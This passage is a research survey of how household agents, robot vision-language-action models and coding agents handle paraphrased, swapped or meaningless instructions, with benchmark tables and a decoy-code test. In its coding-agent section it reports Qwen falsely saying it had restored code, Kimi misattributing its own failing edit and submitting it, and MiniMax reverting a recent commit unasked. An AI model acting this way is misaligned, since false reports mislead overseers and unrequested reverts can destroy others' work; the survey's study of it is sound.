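Two observations suggest that caution alone is not the explanation. First, agents did well with added words. GiGPO-7B succeeded 86.8% of the time, even though "hardcover book" is not an exact match for "book 3" and a closed drawer could hold something labelled "hardcover book". Admittedly, a shared word is stronger evidence of a match than a synonym is. Second, a cautious searcher should return to the book after finding nothing better in the drawers. Agents had 50 steps per run, which may not always be enough to search everything, so it would help to know how often they took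 the object after opening every drawer and cupboard.

In a variant called Self-clarification, the agent's own language model also had to state at each step which of the objects seen so far the user meant, or answer "None". Success with synonyms rose from 15.0% to 41.9% for StraTA-7B, but only from 12.1% to 23.9% for GiGPO-7B. These models had matched most names correctly when they saw the full list, so an incomplete list seems to make the decision harder.

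### BINDIntent

Kim and colleagues then used a separate program, BINDIntent, instead of the agent to decide when to replace the user's noun with one of the house's labels. The program monitors what the agent sees, but does not retrain the agent or choose its actions.

Before the run, a parser extracts the names from the instruction, such as "novel" and "end table". At each step, BINDIntent measures how far each name is from every label seen so far. It represents words as vectors, built partly from a database of relations such as synonymy, and uses the distance

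*d* = 1 − cos(name, label)

which is 0 for an exact match. At step *t*, it considers only labels within a distance of 0.04*t*. Early in a run, almost nothing but an exact match qualifies, and the limit loosens as the agent explores.

BINDIntent then estimates *p*, the probability that an object not yet seen would be a worse match than the best one so far. It does this by fitting a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve for positive quantities, to the distances of the *n* labels under consideration. For a given shape β of the curve,

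*p* = ( *S* / (*S* + *d**^β) )ⁿ, where *S* = Σ *d*ᵢ^β

and *d** is the smallest distance. The program averages this over the plausible values of β.

Suppose three labels are at distances 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and β is 2. Then *S* = 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.49 = 0.94, and *p* = (0.94/1.03)³ ≈ 0.76. If the closest label were at 0.5 instead, *p* would be 0.54, because that label would stand out less from the others.

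When *k* places are unexplored, the current best match has probability *P* = *p*ᵏ of remaining the best after the agent explores them all. In the first case, three drawers are closed, so *P* = 0.76³ ≈ 0.44. If the agent opens two of them and nothing else changes, *P* rises to 0.76, and once all three are open it is 1.

Finally, BINDIntent chooses at random whether to commit, with the chance at each step set so that the total probability of having committed equals the highest *P* so far. When *P* rises from 0.44 to 0.76, the chance of committing at that step is (0.76 − 0.44)/(1 − 0.44), or about 57%. After BINDIntent commits, the agent reads "book" where the user wrote "novel". If a closer label turns up later, BINDIntent switches to it.

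GiGPO-7B's success rate across all paraphrases rose from 61.8% to 77.4%. It rose from 12.1% to 57.6% with object synonyms and hardly changed with the original object names. With synonyms, the eight trained agents in ALFWorld gained between 17.5 and 49.1 percentage points, and the models that had only a prompt gained between 9.6 and 21.1.

Since the agent itself stayed the same, it must already have been able to find, carry and deliver the objects. It lacked the link between the user's word and the label. The gain does not show why the link was missing, because BINDIntent uses its own source of synonyms instead of the agent's knowledge. The quality of that source also affects the result. With a more general-purpose set of word vectors, GiGPO-7B reached only 35.1% with synonyms. The agent still depends on the familiar labels as much as before, since the program works by restoring them.

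Kim and colleagues also used BINDIntent to test how caution affects success. They ran a version that ignored unexplored places and committed as soon as any label came within the distance limit. GiGPO-7B's success with synonyms rose further, to 65.4%, while its success with the original object names fell from 88.9% to 85.5%. Over all paraphrases, the two versions were almost equal, at 77.2% and 77.4%. A more cautious version, which counted each unexplored place eight times, reached only 41.5% with synonyms. Waiting for unseen objects therefore raises success by a few percentage points in this house when the user uses the original names, which is too little to justify an agent that succeeds only 12.1% of the time with synonyms.

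The largest model in the study, with 24 billion parameters, kept more than half of its success rate when its goals used synonyms, while GiGPO-7B kept about a seventh. Such a program may therefore be less necessary for stronger models.

### When the object has another name or is missing

ALFWorld-Para contains only goal-preserving edits, and the requested object is always in the house. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also tested what models do when the object is missing. They gave twelve language models, mostly from 2024 and early 2025, a household task and a complete list of the objects in the scene, and asked for a formal statement of the goal. The 2,574 modified prompts came from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The models did not act, so the study measures errors in written goals. An agent might correct some of these errors after a failed action.

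There were four kinds of edit. The first replaced the names of objects in the scene with synonyms, so the task mentioned a "bucket" but the scene listed a "pail". In ALFWorld-Para, the user's words were changed instead of the labels. The second added distractors to the task, such as a warning not to bump into a printer that was not there. The third removed an object the task needed, and the fourth replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one.

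The table gives the share of objects in the models' answers that were not in the scene, in per cent, for tasks from VirtualHome.

| Model | Unedited | Synonyms | Distractors | Needed object removed | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 17.0 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 8.0 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 22.6 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 31.0 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.4 |
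| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

Synonyms caused the fewest errors overall, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with them than with any other edit. In one answer, a model put the detergent in the "pail" and then placed the "bucket" next to the basin. It had apparently recognised that they were the same thing but slipped back to the task's word. The scene list was complete, so the model had no reason to assume there was also an unseen bucket. The problem was much smaller in BEHAVIOR, where GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several other models made no such errors with synonyms.

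The scoring is sometimes strict. When the task warned about the absent printer, one model added the goal of not touching it, which counts as an error even though it would do no harm.

Removing an object the task needs is a goal-changing edit, and Chakraborty and colleagues count a refusal or an empty plan as the correct answer. They measured how often five of the larger models answered this way in VirtualHome, counting only answers that did not invent an object. When a single needed object was missing, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused or gave an empty plan in 20.0% of these answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 5.7%. In scenes unrelated to the task, the rates were 73.7% and 66.4%. The low rates for single removals may overstate the problem, because someone who is out of soap might still want the clothes put in the washing machine.

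Many of the other answers replaced the missing object with one that was available. Asked to turn on a washing machine in a bathroom without one, a model turned on the shower. Another model's answer stated that there was no cat to pick up and changed the goal to picking up some clothes. These answers contain no invented objects, so a test that counted only invented objects would pass them.

BINDIntent could make the same mistake. By step 25, its distance limit reaches 1, which admits labels with no measurable similarity to the user's word. Once the agent has opened everything, the program picks the closest label, so in a house without a cat, it would replace a request for the cat with a request for some other object. ALFWorld-Para cannot reveal this mistake because the requested object is always present, so the program is never wrong to pick something. Removing the book from some of the houses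 where the user asks for a "novel" would show whether an agent, or a program that helps it, can tell a missing object from one with a different name.

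## Robots tested with swapped and meaningless instructions

Unlike ALFWorld agents, which read about a house in text and choose from written commands, a robot has to find the object in a camera image and move an arm to it. *Vision-language-action models* now control many research robots. Developers usually make one by further training a model that already relates images to text, using recordings of robot arms completing tasks. At each step, the model receives the current camera images, the positions of the arm's joints and the instruction, and outputs the next few movements. As with the tool-using agents that learned from recorded runs, training makes the recorded movements more probable. If every recording of one table shows the arm picking up the salad dressing, the model can predict the movements from the image alone, and training does not penalise it for not using the instruction.

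### Edits that should make a robot fail

In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*, Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) paired edits that a robot should withstand with edits that should make it fail. They expected the robot's success rate to stay about the same after a paraphrase and to drop almost to chance after a nonsense instruction.

A simulated robot arm moved objects around a tabletop. The instructions mixed words with pictures, so a picture of an object could replace its name. The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the four models, on the first of four levels of difficulty. One model received the camera image already divided into objects, and the other received it as a grid of patches.

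| Instruction | Model that sees objects | Model that sees patches |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.7 | 63.9 |
| Paraphrased | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Words replaced by random words | 56.7 | 45.2 |
| Words replaced by random characters | 50.8 | 46.7 |
| Words hidden | 36.3 | 26.3 |
| Pictures hidden | 63.6 | 64.8 |

Both models did much better with random words than they would have if they had relied on the words to know what to do. But the instruction still included pictures showing which objects were involved. The last row is stronger evidence of instruction neglect, because the second model did as well without the pictures as with them. It apparently did not need the instruction to identify which objects to move.

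A meaningless instruction gives the robot no goal, so if the robot still completes the task, it must have inferred the task from something else. A failure is harder to interpret, because strange text might disrupt the arm's movements even in a robot whose behavior depends little on what instructions mean.

### A benchmark that repeats its training tasks

Most later studies use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, divided into four suites of ten. In each Object task, the arm puts a different grocery item in a basket, and the other items around it are arranged differently. In the Spatial suite, the arm always puts a black bowl on a plate, and only the starting layout differs. The Goal tasks all use the same scene and include opening a drawer and turning on the stove. The Long tasks have more steps.

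The benchmark tests robots on the tasks they trained on, with the same instructions, objects, surroundings and goals. Only the starting positions change, by amounts a person would hardly notice. *LIBERO-PRO* therefore edits the tasks in several ways. It tests OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. All three score above 90% on the standard benchmark. The table gives their success rates in per cent on one Goal task, putting a wine bottle on a rack.

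| Model | Original | Paraphrased | Objects moved | Task changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| π0 | 68 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 2 |

*LIBERO-PRO* describes these results inconsistently. The introduction says the models cannot follow slightly rephrased instructions, while the results section says they are stable when the wording changes but calls that stability illusory. Success hardly changed with paraphrases, which supports the results section. It fell to almost zero when the task changed, so the introduction's claim holds only for instructions that ask for a different task.

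A score of zero on a changed task does not by itself show that a robot ignored its instruction. The changed tasks had their own objects and target positions, so the robot might have understood the request but been unable to carry it out. The salad dressing test, from the Object suite, is more informative because the scene stayed the same. A model that had learned to put the salad dressing in the basket also did so when told to "grab" it and "set" it there, and when the instruction was "xxx" or "fdsgfdsgsd". When the experimenters put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm reached for the soup.

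### Asking for the tomato sauce

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models or versions of models under seven kinds of change, such as a different camera angle, dimmer light and a reworded instruction. Rewording lowered the models' scores by 25.3 percentage points on average, the second-smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with an improved training recipe, fell from 97.1% to 81.5%.

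The researchers considered three explanations for such a moderate loss. The model might cope well with new wordings, pick out a few keywords, or infer the task from the image. Some rewordings replaced the keywords with descriptions and caused little loss, which is evidence against the keyword explanation. To separate the other two, the researchers first left the instruction blank, and OpenVLA-OFT's score on the Object suite barely changed.

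They then changed the goal. The robot had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, but they asked it for the tomato sauce in the same scene and counted only that as success. The success rate fell nearly to zero. Recordings showed that the arm still tended to carry out the original task, so it could grasp and carry an object but chose the wrong one.

The abstract's conclusion that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely" is too strong for the study's own figures. OpenVLA lost 49.7 points and π0 lost 33.2 when the instructions were reworded, whereas a model that ignored them completely would have lost nothing.

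### When the layout gives the task away

Whether a robot follows its instruction depends largely on whether the scene's layout already predicts the task. Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed this in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* with a cue-conflict test, using 21,350 attempts on OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 on π0.5. They kept the starting scene fixed and gave the robot the instruction for a different task that was possible in that scene. They also degraded the instruction in stages, from the full sentence to a paraphrase, then a sentence with missing words, then gibberish, and finally a blank. After each attempt, they checked the goals of every task in the suite to see whether the robot had done the instructed task, the scene's original task, or neither.

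| Model | Suite | Does the layout predict the task? | Instructed task completed after a swap | Task completed with unreadable instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | No | 97% | 10–13% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | Yes | 0–1% | 97–100% |
| π0.5 | Goal | No | 97% | 7–12% |
| π0.5 | Object | Yes | 28% | 62–72% |

On the Goal suite, both models followed their instructions. When some words were missing, OpenVLA-OFT still completed the instructed task in 67 to 74% of attempts. When the instruction was unreadable, it did one default task, such as turning on the stove. A robot that always does the same one of ten tasks will be right about a tenth of the time, so the 10 to 13% in the table does not mean that the model got any information from the gibberish.

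On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the scene's own task in 97 to 100% of attempts, even when the instruction named another visible item. The Goal and Object suites normally have separately trained versions of the model, but a single version trained on all four suites gave almost the same result, following swapped instructions 98% of the time on Goal and never on Object. Separate training is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two suites.

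π0.5 did not simply ignore the instruction on Object. It completed the instructed task in 28% of attempts, the scene's own task in 30%, and neither in the remaining 42%. The conflicting instruction was strong enough to disrupt the usual behaviour but often too weak to replace it. How far a robot neglects a redundant instruction therefore also depends on the model and its training.

OpenVLA-OFT's results on the Spatial suite fall between its results on the other two. With unreadable instructions, it succeeded in 61 to 64% of attempts, and it tended to complete a given task either every time or never. π0.5 succeeded in 76 to 79%.

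Information theory gives a reason for the pattern, which *LangForce* had already proposed. The amount that the instruction *L* can add to a prediction of the movements *A*, once the robot has seen the image *O*, has an upper limit:

*I*(*A*; *L* | *O*) ≤ *H*(*L* | *O*)

Here *H*(*L* | *O*) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, if each scene appears with ten equally common instructions, and zero if each scene appears with only one. When it is zero, a model gains nothing in training by reading the instruction.

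Xie and Alanwar tried to confirm this by changing the training data. They trained OpenVLA on the Goal suite with a coloured square in the corner of one camera image, using a different colour for each task. Because the square revealed the task in every training image, the robot should have stopped following the instruction if predictability were the only factor. It still followed swapped instructions in 92% of attempts, compared with 93% for a version trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it did the task that the colour indicated only 7 to 8% of the time.

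Their explanation is that the base model could already use language, so it solved the training problem by reading the instruction before it had any reason to learn the colours. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which a fluent reader cannot help reading the word "red" when asked to name the green ink it is printed in. The explanation is plausible but rests on one fairly short training run. A small square may also be easier to overlook than the layout of a whole table. The remaining evidence is a correlation across three suites, which fits the information account but does not prove it.

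The 97% on the Goal suite may only show that the robot had learned to connect ten sentences with ten movements, because the swapped instructions were sentences it had practised in that scene. In *LIBERO-PRO*, a robot could put a bowl on the stove or turn on the stove when told to do one of them, but it consistently failed when one instruction asked for both.

### Swapped words and swapped fruit

In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran another simulation with a version of π0.5 that had learned to put a named fruit on a plate. With both fruits present, they changed only the fruit named in the instruction, for example from "pear" to "peach". The arm reached for the fruit named originally in all 10 attempts.

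They also did the reverse, keeping the instruction the same and swapping the positions of the named fruit and another object. The goal stayed the same, but the arm grasped the named fruit in only 3 of 18 attempts. In the others it reached for the place where the fruit had been. The robot seems to have memorised that location instead of looking for a pear, which it could have done without reading the instruction. The figure of 3 in 18 may slightly understate its ability, because reaching the right fruit but failing to grasp it would count as a failure.

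Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same preference on real robots. They asked the robot for a different object that it could see and reach, and recorded which object it handled. Besides π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, they tested two *world-action models*, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the robot completed the task with each object.

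| Setting | Model | Object in the new instruction | Object in the original instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Object suite | π0.5 | 11.5 | 69.5 |
| LIBERO Object suite | GR00T N1.7 | 0.5 | 90.9 |
| LIBERO Object suite | FastWAM | 0.0 | 95.0 |
| LIBERO Object suite | LingBot-VA | 1.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 5.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 3.3 | 90.8 |

π0.5 obeyed less often here than in the cue-conflict study, which found 28% on the same suite. The two studies used their own sets of instructions and their own ways of judging the outcome, so the exact rate is uncertain. In both, the robot failed to complete the newly requested task most of the time.

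### Words that affect the robot without choosing the target

Jiang and colleagues found that the words do reach the part of the model that controls the arm, although these results could suggest otherwise. In a second experiment, they replaced either the object names or the whole instruction with random text and measured how often the robot still did the original task. Success rates are in per cent.

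| Suite | Instruction | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | FastWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Original | 98.2 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Object | Random nouns | 96.6 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 83.4 |
| Object | Random sentence | 64.9 | 52.8 | 87.0 | 49.2 |
| Goal | Original | 98.0 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Goal | Random nouns | 81.5 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 61.4 |
| Goal | Random sentence | 11.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 12.0 |

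On the Object suite, GR00T N1.7 and LingBot-VA succeeded about half as often when given a random sentence, but a clear request for another object hardly ever made them switch to it. So the instruction can affect whether the robot completes its task without determining which object it picks up. A random sentence may lower performance only because it is unlike anything in training.

Random nouns have a surprisingly small effect on the Goal suite, where the scene does not reveal the task. π0.5 still did the intended task in 81.5% of attempts when random nouns replaced every object name. The remaining words, such as the verb and the position, may be enough to identify which of the ten familiar sentences the instruction came from, which would be literal anchoring to the sentence pattern.

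Jiang and colleagues also looked at the models' internal predictions. A model computes its movements in many layers, and they applied its final output step to each layer in turn, to see what movement it would predict at that point. For an edited instruction *q*, they measured

*D* = (1/*d*) ‖ *â*(*q*) − *â*(original) ‖²

where *â* is the predicted movement and *d* is a normalising count. *D* is zero if the edit makes no difference. It was smallest when they replaced a noun with one for an object outside the scene, larger when they named another object in the scene, and generally largest for random sentences. The models' intermediate predictions therefore did respond to a new target. But *D* measures only the size of the change. A prediction could shift without moving any closer to the newly requested object.

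A *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, also identified the requested object with almost perfect accuracy in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. This is only weak evidence that the models use the instruction, because the probe used activity at the positions of the instruction's words. A model that has read "BBQ sauce" will carry traces of those words there whether or not it uses them.

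Other measurements suggest that the words had little influence on the models. Instruction words supplied about a quarter of the measured input to π0.5's movements on LIBERO and about a tenth on the real robot. Camera images or joint positions supplied more. In one example, when the target changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the words for the new target still directed the model's attention to the tomato sauce. Training on the robot tasks had also made the model's activity group more by scene and less by requested object. Jiang and colleagues point out that none of this establishes what causes the failure. Establishing the cause would require changing the activity and checking whether the arm picks up something else.

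Bhardwaj and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained a probe to estimate how much of the task was left. The probe did well on normal runs, but when they swapped the name of the fruit, its estimate stayed almost the same, as if the robot were making progress on the new request. A second probe, trained to estimate no progress whenever the noun was wrong, learned to distinguish the two cases. The model therefore contained some information about the mismatch between word and action, although the robot did not act on it.

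The claim that robots ignore language is accurate for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, where gibberish instructions changed nothing. It is less accurate for π0.5 and several other models, where the instruction influences the robot's movements but rarely determines its target when the scene suggests another one.

### Why paraphrases give the wrong impression

Paraphrase tests of robots give different results for how much wording matters, partly because they reword different things. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied the wording of actions and objects separately, a scheme that ALFWorld-Para later adapted for household agents. Paraphrasing lowered success by 22 to 52 percentage points across seven versions of five models, and most failures came from new words for objects. The paraphrases in *LIBERO-PRO* that did not lower success were closer to the original, such as "grab"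 for "pick up". *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that newer models' success rates on the same paraphrases range from 51.16% to 82.24%, and the model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth.

Harder rewordings can reveal a dependence on familiar names that easy ones don't. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reworded instructions such as "put the wine bottle on top of the cabinet" in several ways. With light rewording, π0 succeeded in 91.4% of attempts. Its success rate fell to 7.4% when objects were described instead of named, with the bottle becoming "the sealed container typically used for pouring grape-based drinks". The rate for π0.5 fell from 95.0% to 30.4%. People might also hesitate over such instructions, so part of the drop may reflect how hard the descriptions are to understand.

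When editing an instruction lowers a robot's success rate only slightly, the robot may have understood the instruction or ignored it. A tester who gave OpenVLA-OFT only goal-preserving edits would conclude that it is more robust on the Object suite than on the Goal suite. On Object, it completes the scene's task in 97 to 100% of attempts whatever the instruction says. On Goal, it copes well with a paraphrase but does worse when words are missing. Harsher edits would make the difference look larger. A single swapped instruction reverses the tester's conclusion, because the robot obeys it 97% of the time on Goal and almost never on Object.

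Paraphrases written by people show some of the same pattern. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026), OpenVLA lost 19.3 points on the Goal suite and 7.3 on the Object suite, while π0 lost 13.0 and 7.8, respectively. A third model, UniAct, lost more on Object (41.9 points) than on Goal (25.8), so a change of wording can reduce a robot's performance even when the layout reveals the task.

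The same confusion can affect attempts to improve robots. Zhan and colleagues propose a method that compares a model's outputs with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference, to give language more influence. They report that it raised π0's success with a blank instruction from 25.2% to 63.4%, and they include that figure in an average where higher is better. By the standard that Parekh and colleagues set in 2024, a robot has become worse if it completes the original task more often when the instruction is blank. Some people might prefer a robot that guesses the usual task when an instruction is lost, but that is a different ability from following instructions.

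Newer benchmarks include swapped instructions, which paraphrase tests lack. *LangGap* (2026) adds 59 tasks that start from the same scenes as existing ones, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction. *When Vision Overrides Language* also counts how often the gripper touches the requested object, even if the robot fails to finish the task. A success rate alone would not show that a robot followed the instruction when it reached for the requested peach but dropped it.

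## Coding agents in rewritten repositories

Most of the robot experiments edited the instruction and left the table unchanged. Researchers who test coding agents can instead rewrite the code around a bug without changing what the code does, and ask the agent for the same repair.

A coding agent works in a repository, the folder of files that makes up a software project. It receives an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature, then searches and edits the files and runs programs until it considers the issue resolved. SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark, contains 500 issues from public Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that fail before the fix and must pass after it, and tests that already pass and must still pass afterward.

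An agent can make a lot of progress on such a task by matching words. According to *LARGER* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex look for relevant files with keyword tools such as grep, which lists every line containing a given text. This method suits benchmark issues because they often name parts of the code. *Multi-CoLoR* (2026) reports that 26.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified contain fewer than two code terms, compared with 64.2% of one company's internal issues. *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) reports that existing tools for finding the relevant code perform poorly when a request contains no matching keywords.

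### Rewritten code and planted decoys

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, use 14 kinds of rewriting that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Suppose an issue complains that `choose_carrier` returns "post" for a parcel of exactly 20 kg, when it should return "courier". The faulty code is:

```python
def choose_carrier(weight):
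    limit = 20
    if weight > limit:
        return "courier"
    else:
        return "post"
```

The repair is to replace `>` with `>=`. One kind of rewriting renames a local variable, and another swaps the two branches of an `if` statement. Together they produce:

```python
def choose_carrier(weight):
    bound = 20
    if not (weight > bound):
        return "post"
    else:
        return "courier"
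```

A 20 kg parcel still goes by post, so the bug and its repair are the same. Two other kinds of rewriting plant decoys, for instance in code that handles invoices:

```python
class Invoice:
    def total(self):
        label = "courier"
        return self.net + self.tax

    def choose_carrier(self, *args, **kwargs):
        if False:
            result = args
            return result
```

Nothing reads the variable `label`, and `if False` keeps the body of the second method from running. But an agent that searches for "courier" or `choose_carrier` now finds this file as well as the right one.

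The decoys test literal anchoring more directly than the other kinds of rewriting. After a renaming or a branch swap, an agent may do worse because the code is harder to read. A decoy leaves the faulty function as readable as before but adds a false match for a word in the issue, so following the word can lead the agent away from the function it needs to fix. This is a cue-conflict test, like moving the "book" label to a ceramic bowl. In a game, useless objects can serve as decoys.

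However, the conflict is only partial. The real function keeps its name, so a search returns both. The program that creates the rewritten versions always includes the files that the reference repair edits, so some decoys can be in the right file, where following them does little harm.

Even small rewritings can change what a program does. Swapping the two sides of `a + b` is safe for numbers but not for text, and an unused variable can affect a function that lists its own variables while it runs. Mahmud and colleagues therefore made a change only where they could establish from the code that it was safe. To check their rules, they applied each kind of rewriting everywhere it was allowed in three projects with about 43,000 tests in total, and every test gave the same result as before. Before each agent run, they also confirmed that the rewritten repository still failed the tests that the repair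 should fix and passed the others. These checks are strong evidence that the rewritten programs behaved the same, but they don't prove it, because code that no test covers could have changed.

### 17,280 runs

The experiment covers 54 issues that Claude Opus 4.5 had already resolved, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks. Mahmud and colleagues ran Opus and three other models (Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B) in two *scaffolds*, the software that lets a language model use tools and act over many steps. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line. OpenCode adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing, and can hand parts of the work to other agents. Four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks make 16 configurations.

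An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next, so each agent attempted each issue 20 times in the original repository and once in each of 20 rewritten versions, for a total of 54 × 8 × 40 = 17,280 runs. For each version, a program chose three of the 14 kinds of rewriting at random and applied them at 70% of the possible places in the files it selected. This affected at least 7% of the lines in a typical version.

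Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the drop was statistically significant in 6. The table gives the average drop in percentage points and some results for single models.

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Average drop, four models | Single models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE agent | 1.25 | Opus 1.8, Qwen 0.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 1.65 | Qwen 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE agent | 1.88 | Opus 6.7 |
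| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 3.65 | Opus had the smallest drop of the four |

Opus's drop of 6.7 points is the largest in the study. The other three models in the same row lost about 0.3 points on average, and in the second row the three models other than Qwen lost about 0.5. No model was robust throughout. On the same issues, Qwen's score barely changed after the rewriting in one scaffold but fell more than any other model's in the other.

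Three issues account for about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop, with an average loss of nearly 40 points each. Two come from Open Library, a catalogue of books, and the third comes from Element Web, a chat program. The rewriting probably doesn't explain the Element Web loss, because it applies only to Python and that repository is mostly TypeScript, so little of the code can have changed. Success rates on some other issues rose after the rewriting. In OpenCode, MiniMax's rate rose by 55 points on one issue from the charting library seaborn.

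Token costs rose more consistently than success rates fell. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, cost rose in all eight configurations, by up to 23.0%, and agents took up to 9.9% more steps. On SWE-bench Pro, cost rose clearly only with OpenCode. Most agents also took in more text at each step, which is consistent with reading longer files.

### Agents that fell for the decoys or removed them

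Mahmud and colleagues examined 20 runs in detail. In one, Opus searched Open Library for a keyword from the issue, and several planted decoy strings containing that keyword misled it. This is the study's clearest example of literal anchoring. But the researchers picked many of these runs because of large drops, high costs or signs that the rewriting had mattered, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often decoys mislead an agent.

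Other agents noticed that someone had tampered with the code. While working on the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax found in the version history that the latest change had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version before making its final edits. Qwen decided to do the same in the plotting library Matplotlib, but several times said it had restored the code when it had not yet done so. While repairing the bug it was given, Opus also cleaned up some of the rewritten code, which made its repair larger and gave it more chances to break something. When Kimi's own edit caused a test to fail, Kimi attributed the failure to a text string that the rewriting had split in two, and submitted the faulty repair.

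An agent that restores the original code avoids the test, but its run still counts as one in a rewritten repository, which tends to make the measured drop too small. When the number of decoys was unlimited, agents restored the original so often that Mahmud and colleagues capped the decoys at five keywords per version and about ten files per keyword. The cap keeps the test usable but makes it milder. Removing the decoys is not a failure to follow the goal, since the agent has to recognise that the code is pointless. In a real project, though, the latest change might be a colleague's work, and an agent that discarded it without asking could do serious damage.

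### How much of the drop comes from decoys?

The published averages mix all 14 kinds of rewriting. Each version contains three kinds, and two of the 14 are decoys, so the share of versions that draw at least one kind of decoy is

1 − (12 × 11 × 10)/(14 × 13 × 12) ≈ 40%

Opus's average drop of 6.7 points doesn't show how much the decoys contributed. They could have caused all of it, which would mean a drop of about 17 points in the versions that contained them, or the other rewritings could have caused all of it. In their appendices, Mahmud and colleagues define tests that would help to separate these effects, but they have not run them. One test applies a single kind of rewriting at a time, another uses only changes that a programmer might ordinarily make, and a third adds decoys for up to 20 keywords to the files that need repair.

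Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did test different kinds of edit separately, but without decoys. They ran mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified after rewording the issue, replacing the repository's own names, reordering the code within files, or rewriting the code near the bug. The table gives the percentage of issues resolved.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
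|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |

Replacing names lowered the agents' scores the most. For example, `QuerySet`, a class in the web framework Django, might become `LedgerSuite`. The software makes the same replacements in the issue, so the names there still match those in the code. The coding agents' failures therefore had a different cause from those of the household agents, which failed to connect "novel" with "book". Rewording the issue, which included leaving out inessential names, lowered scores by at most 2 points.

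Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned these public repositories in training and relied partly on familiar names to navigate them. On one Django issue, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the altered one, and submitted the same repair both times. Another explanation for the extra actions is that "ledger" is a misleading name for a database query and would slow down any reader.

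To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues newer than the model. It resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the edits. This supports the explanation based on memory, but only weakly, because even if the edits had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on the older issues, it would have lost only four or five of the 19.

### The Delft thesis

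Drăgoi's (2026) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?*, found that rewriting repositories had almost no effect on two widely used agents, Claude Code and Codex. Drăgoi ran both on 25 issues from two Java projects, ten times per version. In the first altered version, about 900 classes, methods and variables had new but sensible names, and a language model updated the issue to match. The second version added restructured loops and conditions, and the third added a shuffled method order.

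None of the rewritten versions significantly changed the average score in paired comparisons. Claude Code's score rose by 1.6 to 2.6 points, and Codex's stayed within 1.3 points of the original. Without the runs where the code failed to compile, both agents' scores stayed within 0.3 points of the original. With all the changes combined, both agents read about 15% more lines of code, though the evidence for this increase is weak.

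The thesis measures the share of tests that pass, which is a less demanding score than the share of issues resolved, used in the other studies. Most of the issues that Drăgoi analysed have between 100 and 400 tests, including ones that pass before any repair, so an agent could miss the bug and still score highly. The renaming also covered only the files that the correct repair edits and others closely connected to them, so code elsewhere remained familiar. The thesis shows that the changes seldom caused large failures, but it could have missed a modest fall in the number of issues resolved.

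### Models that repair code in one pass

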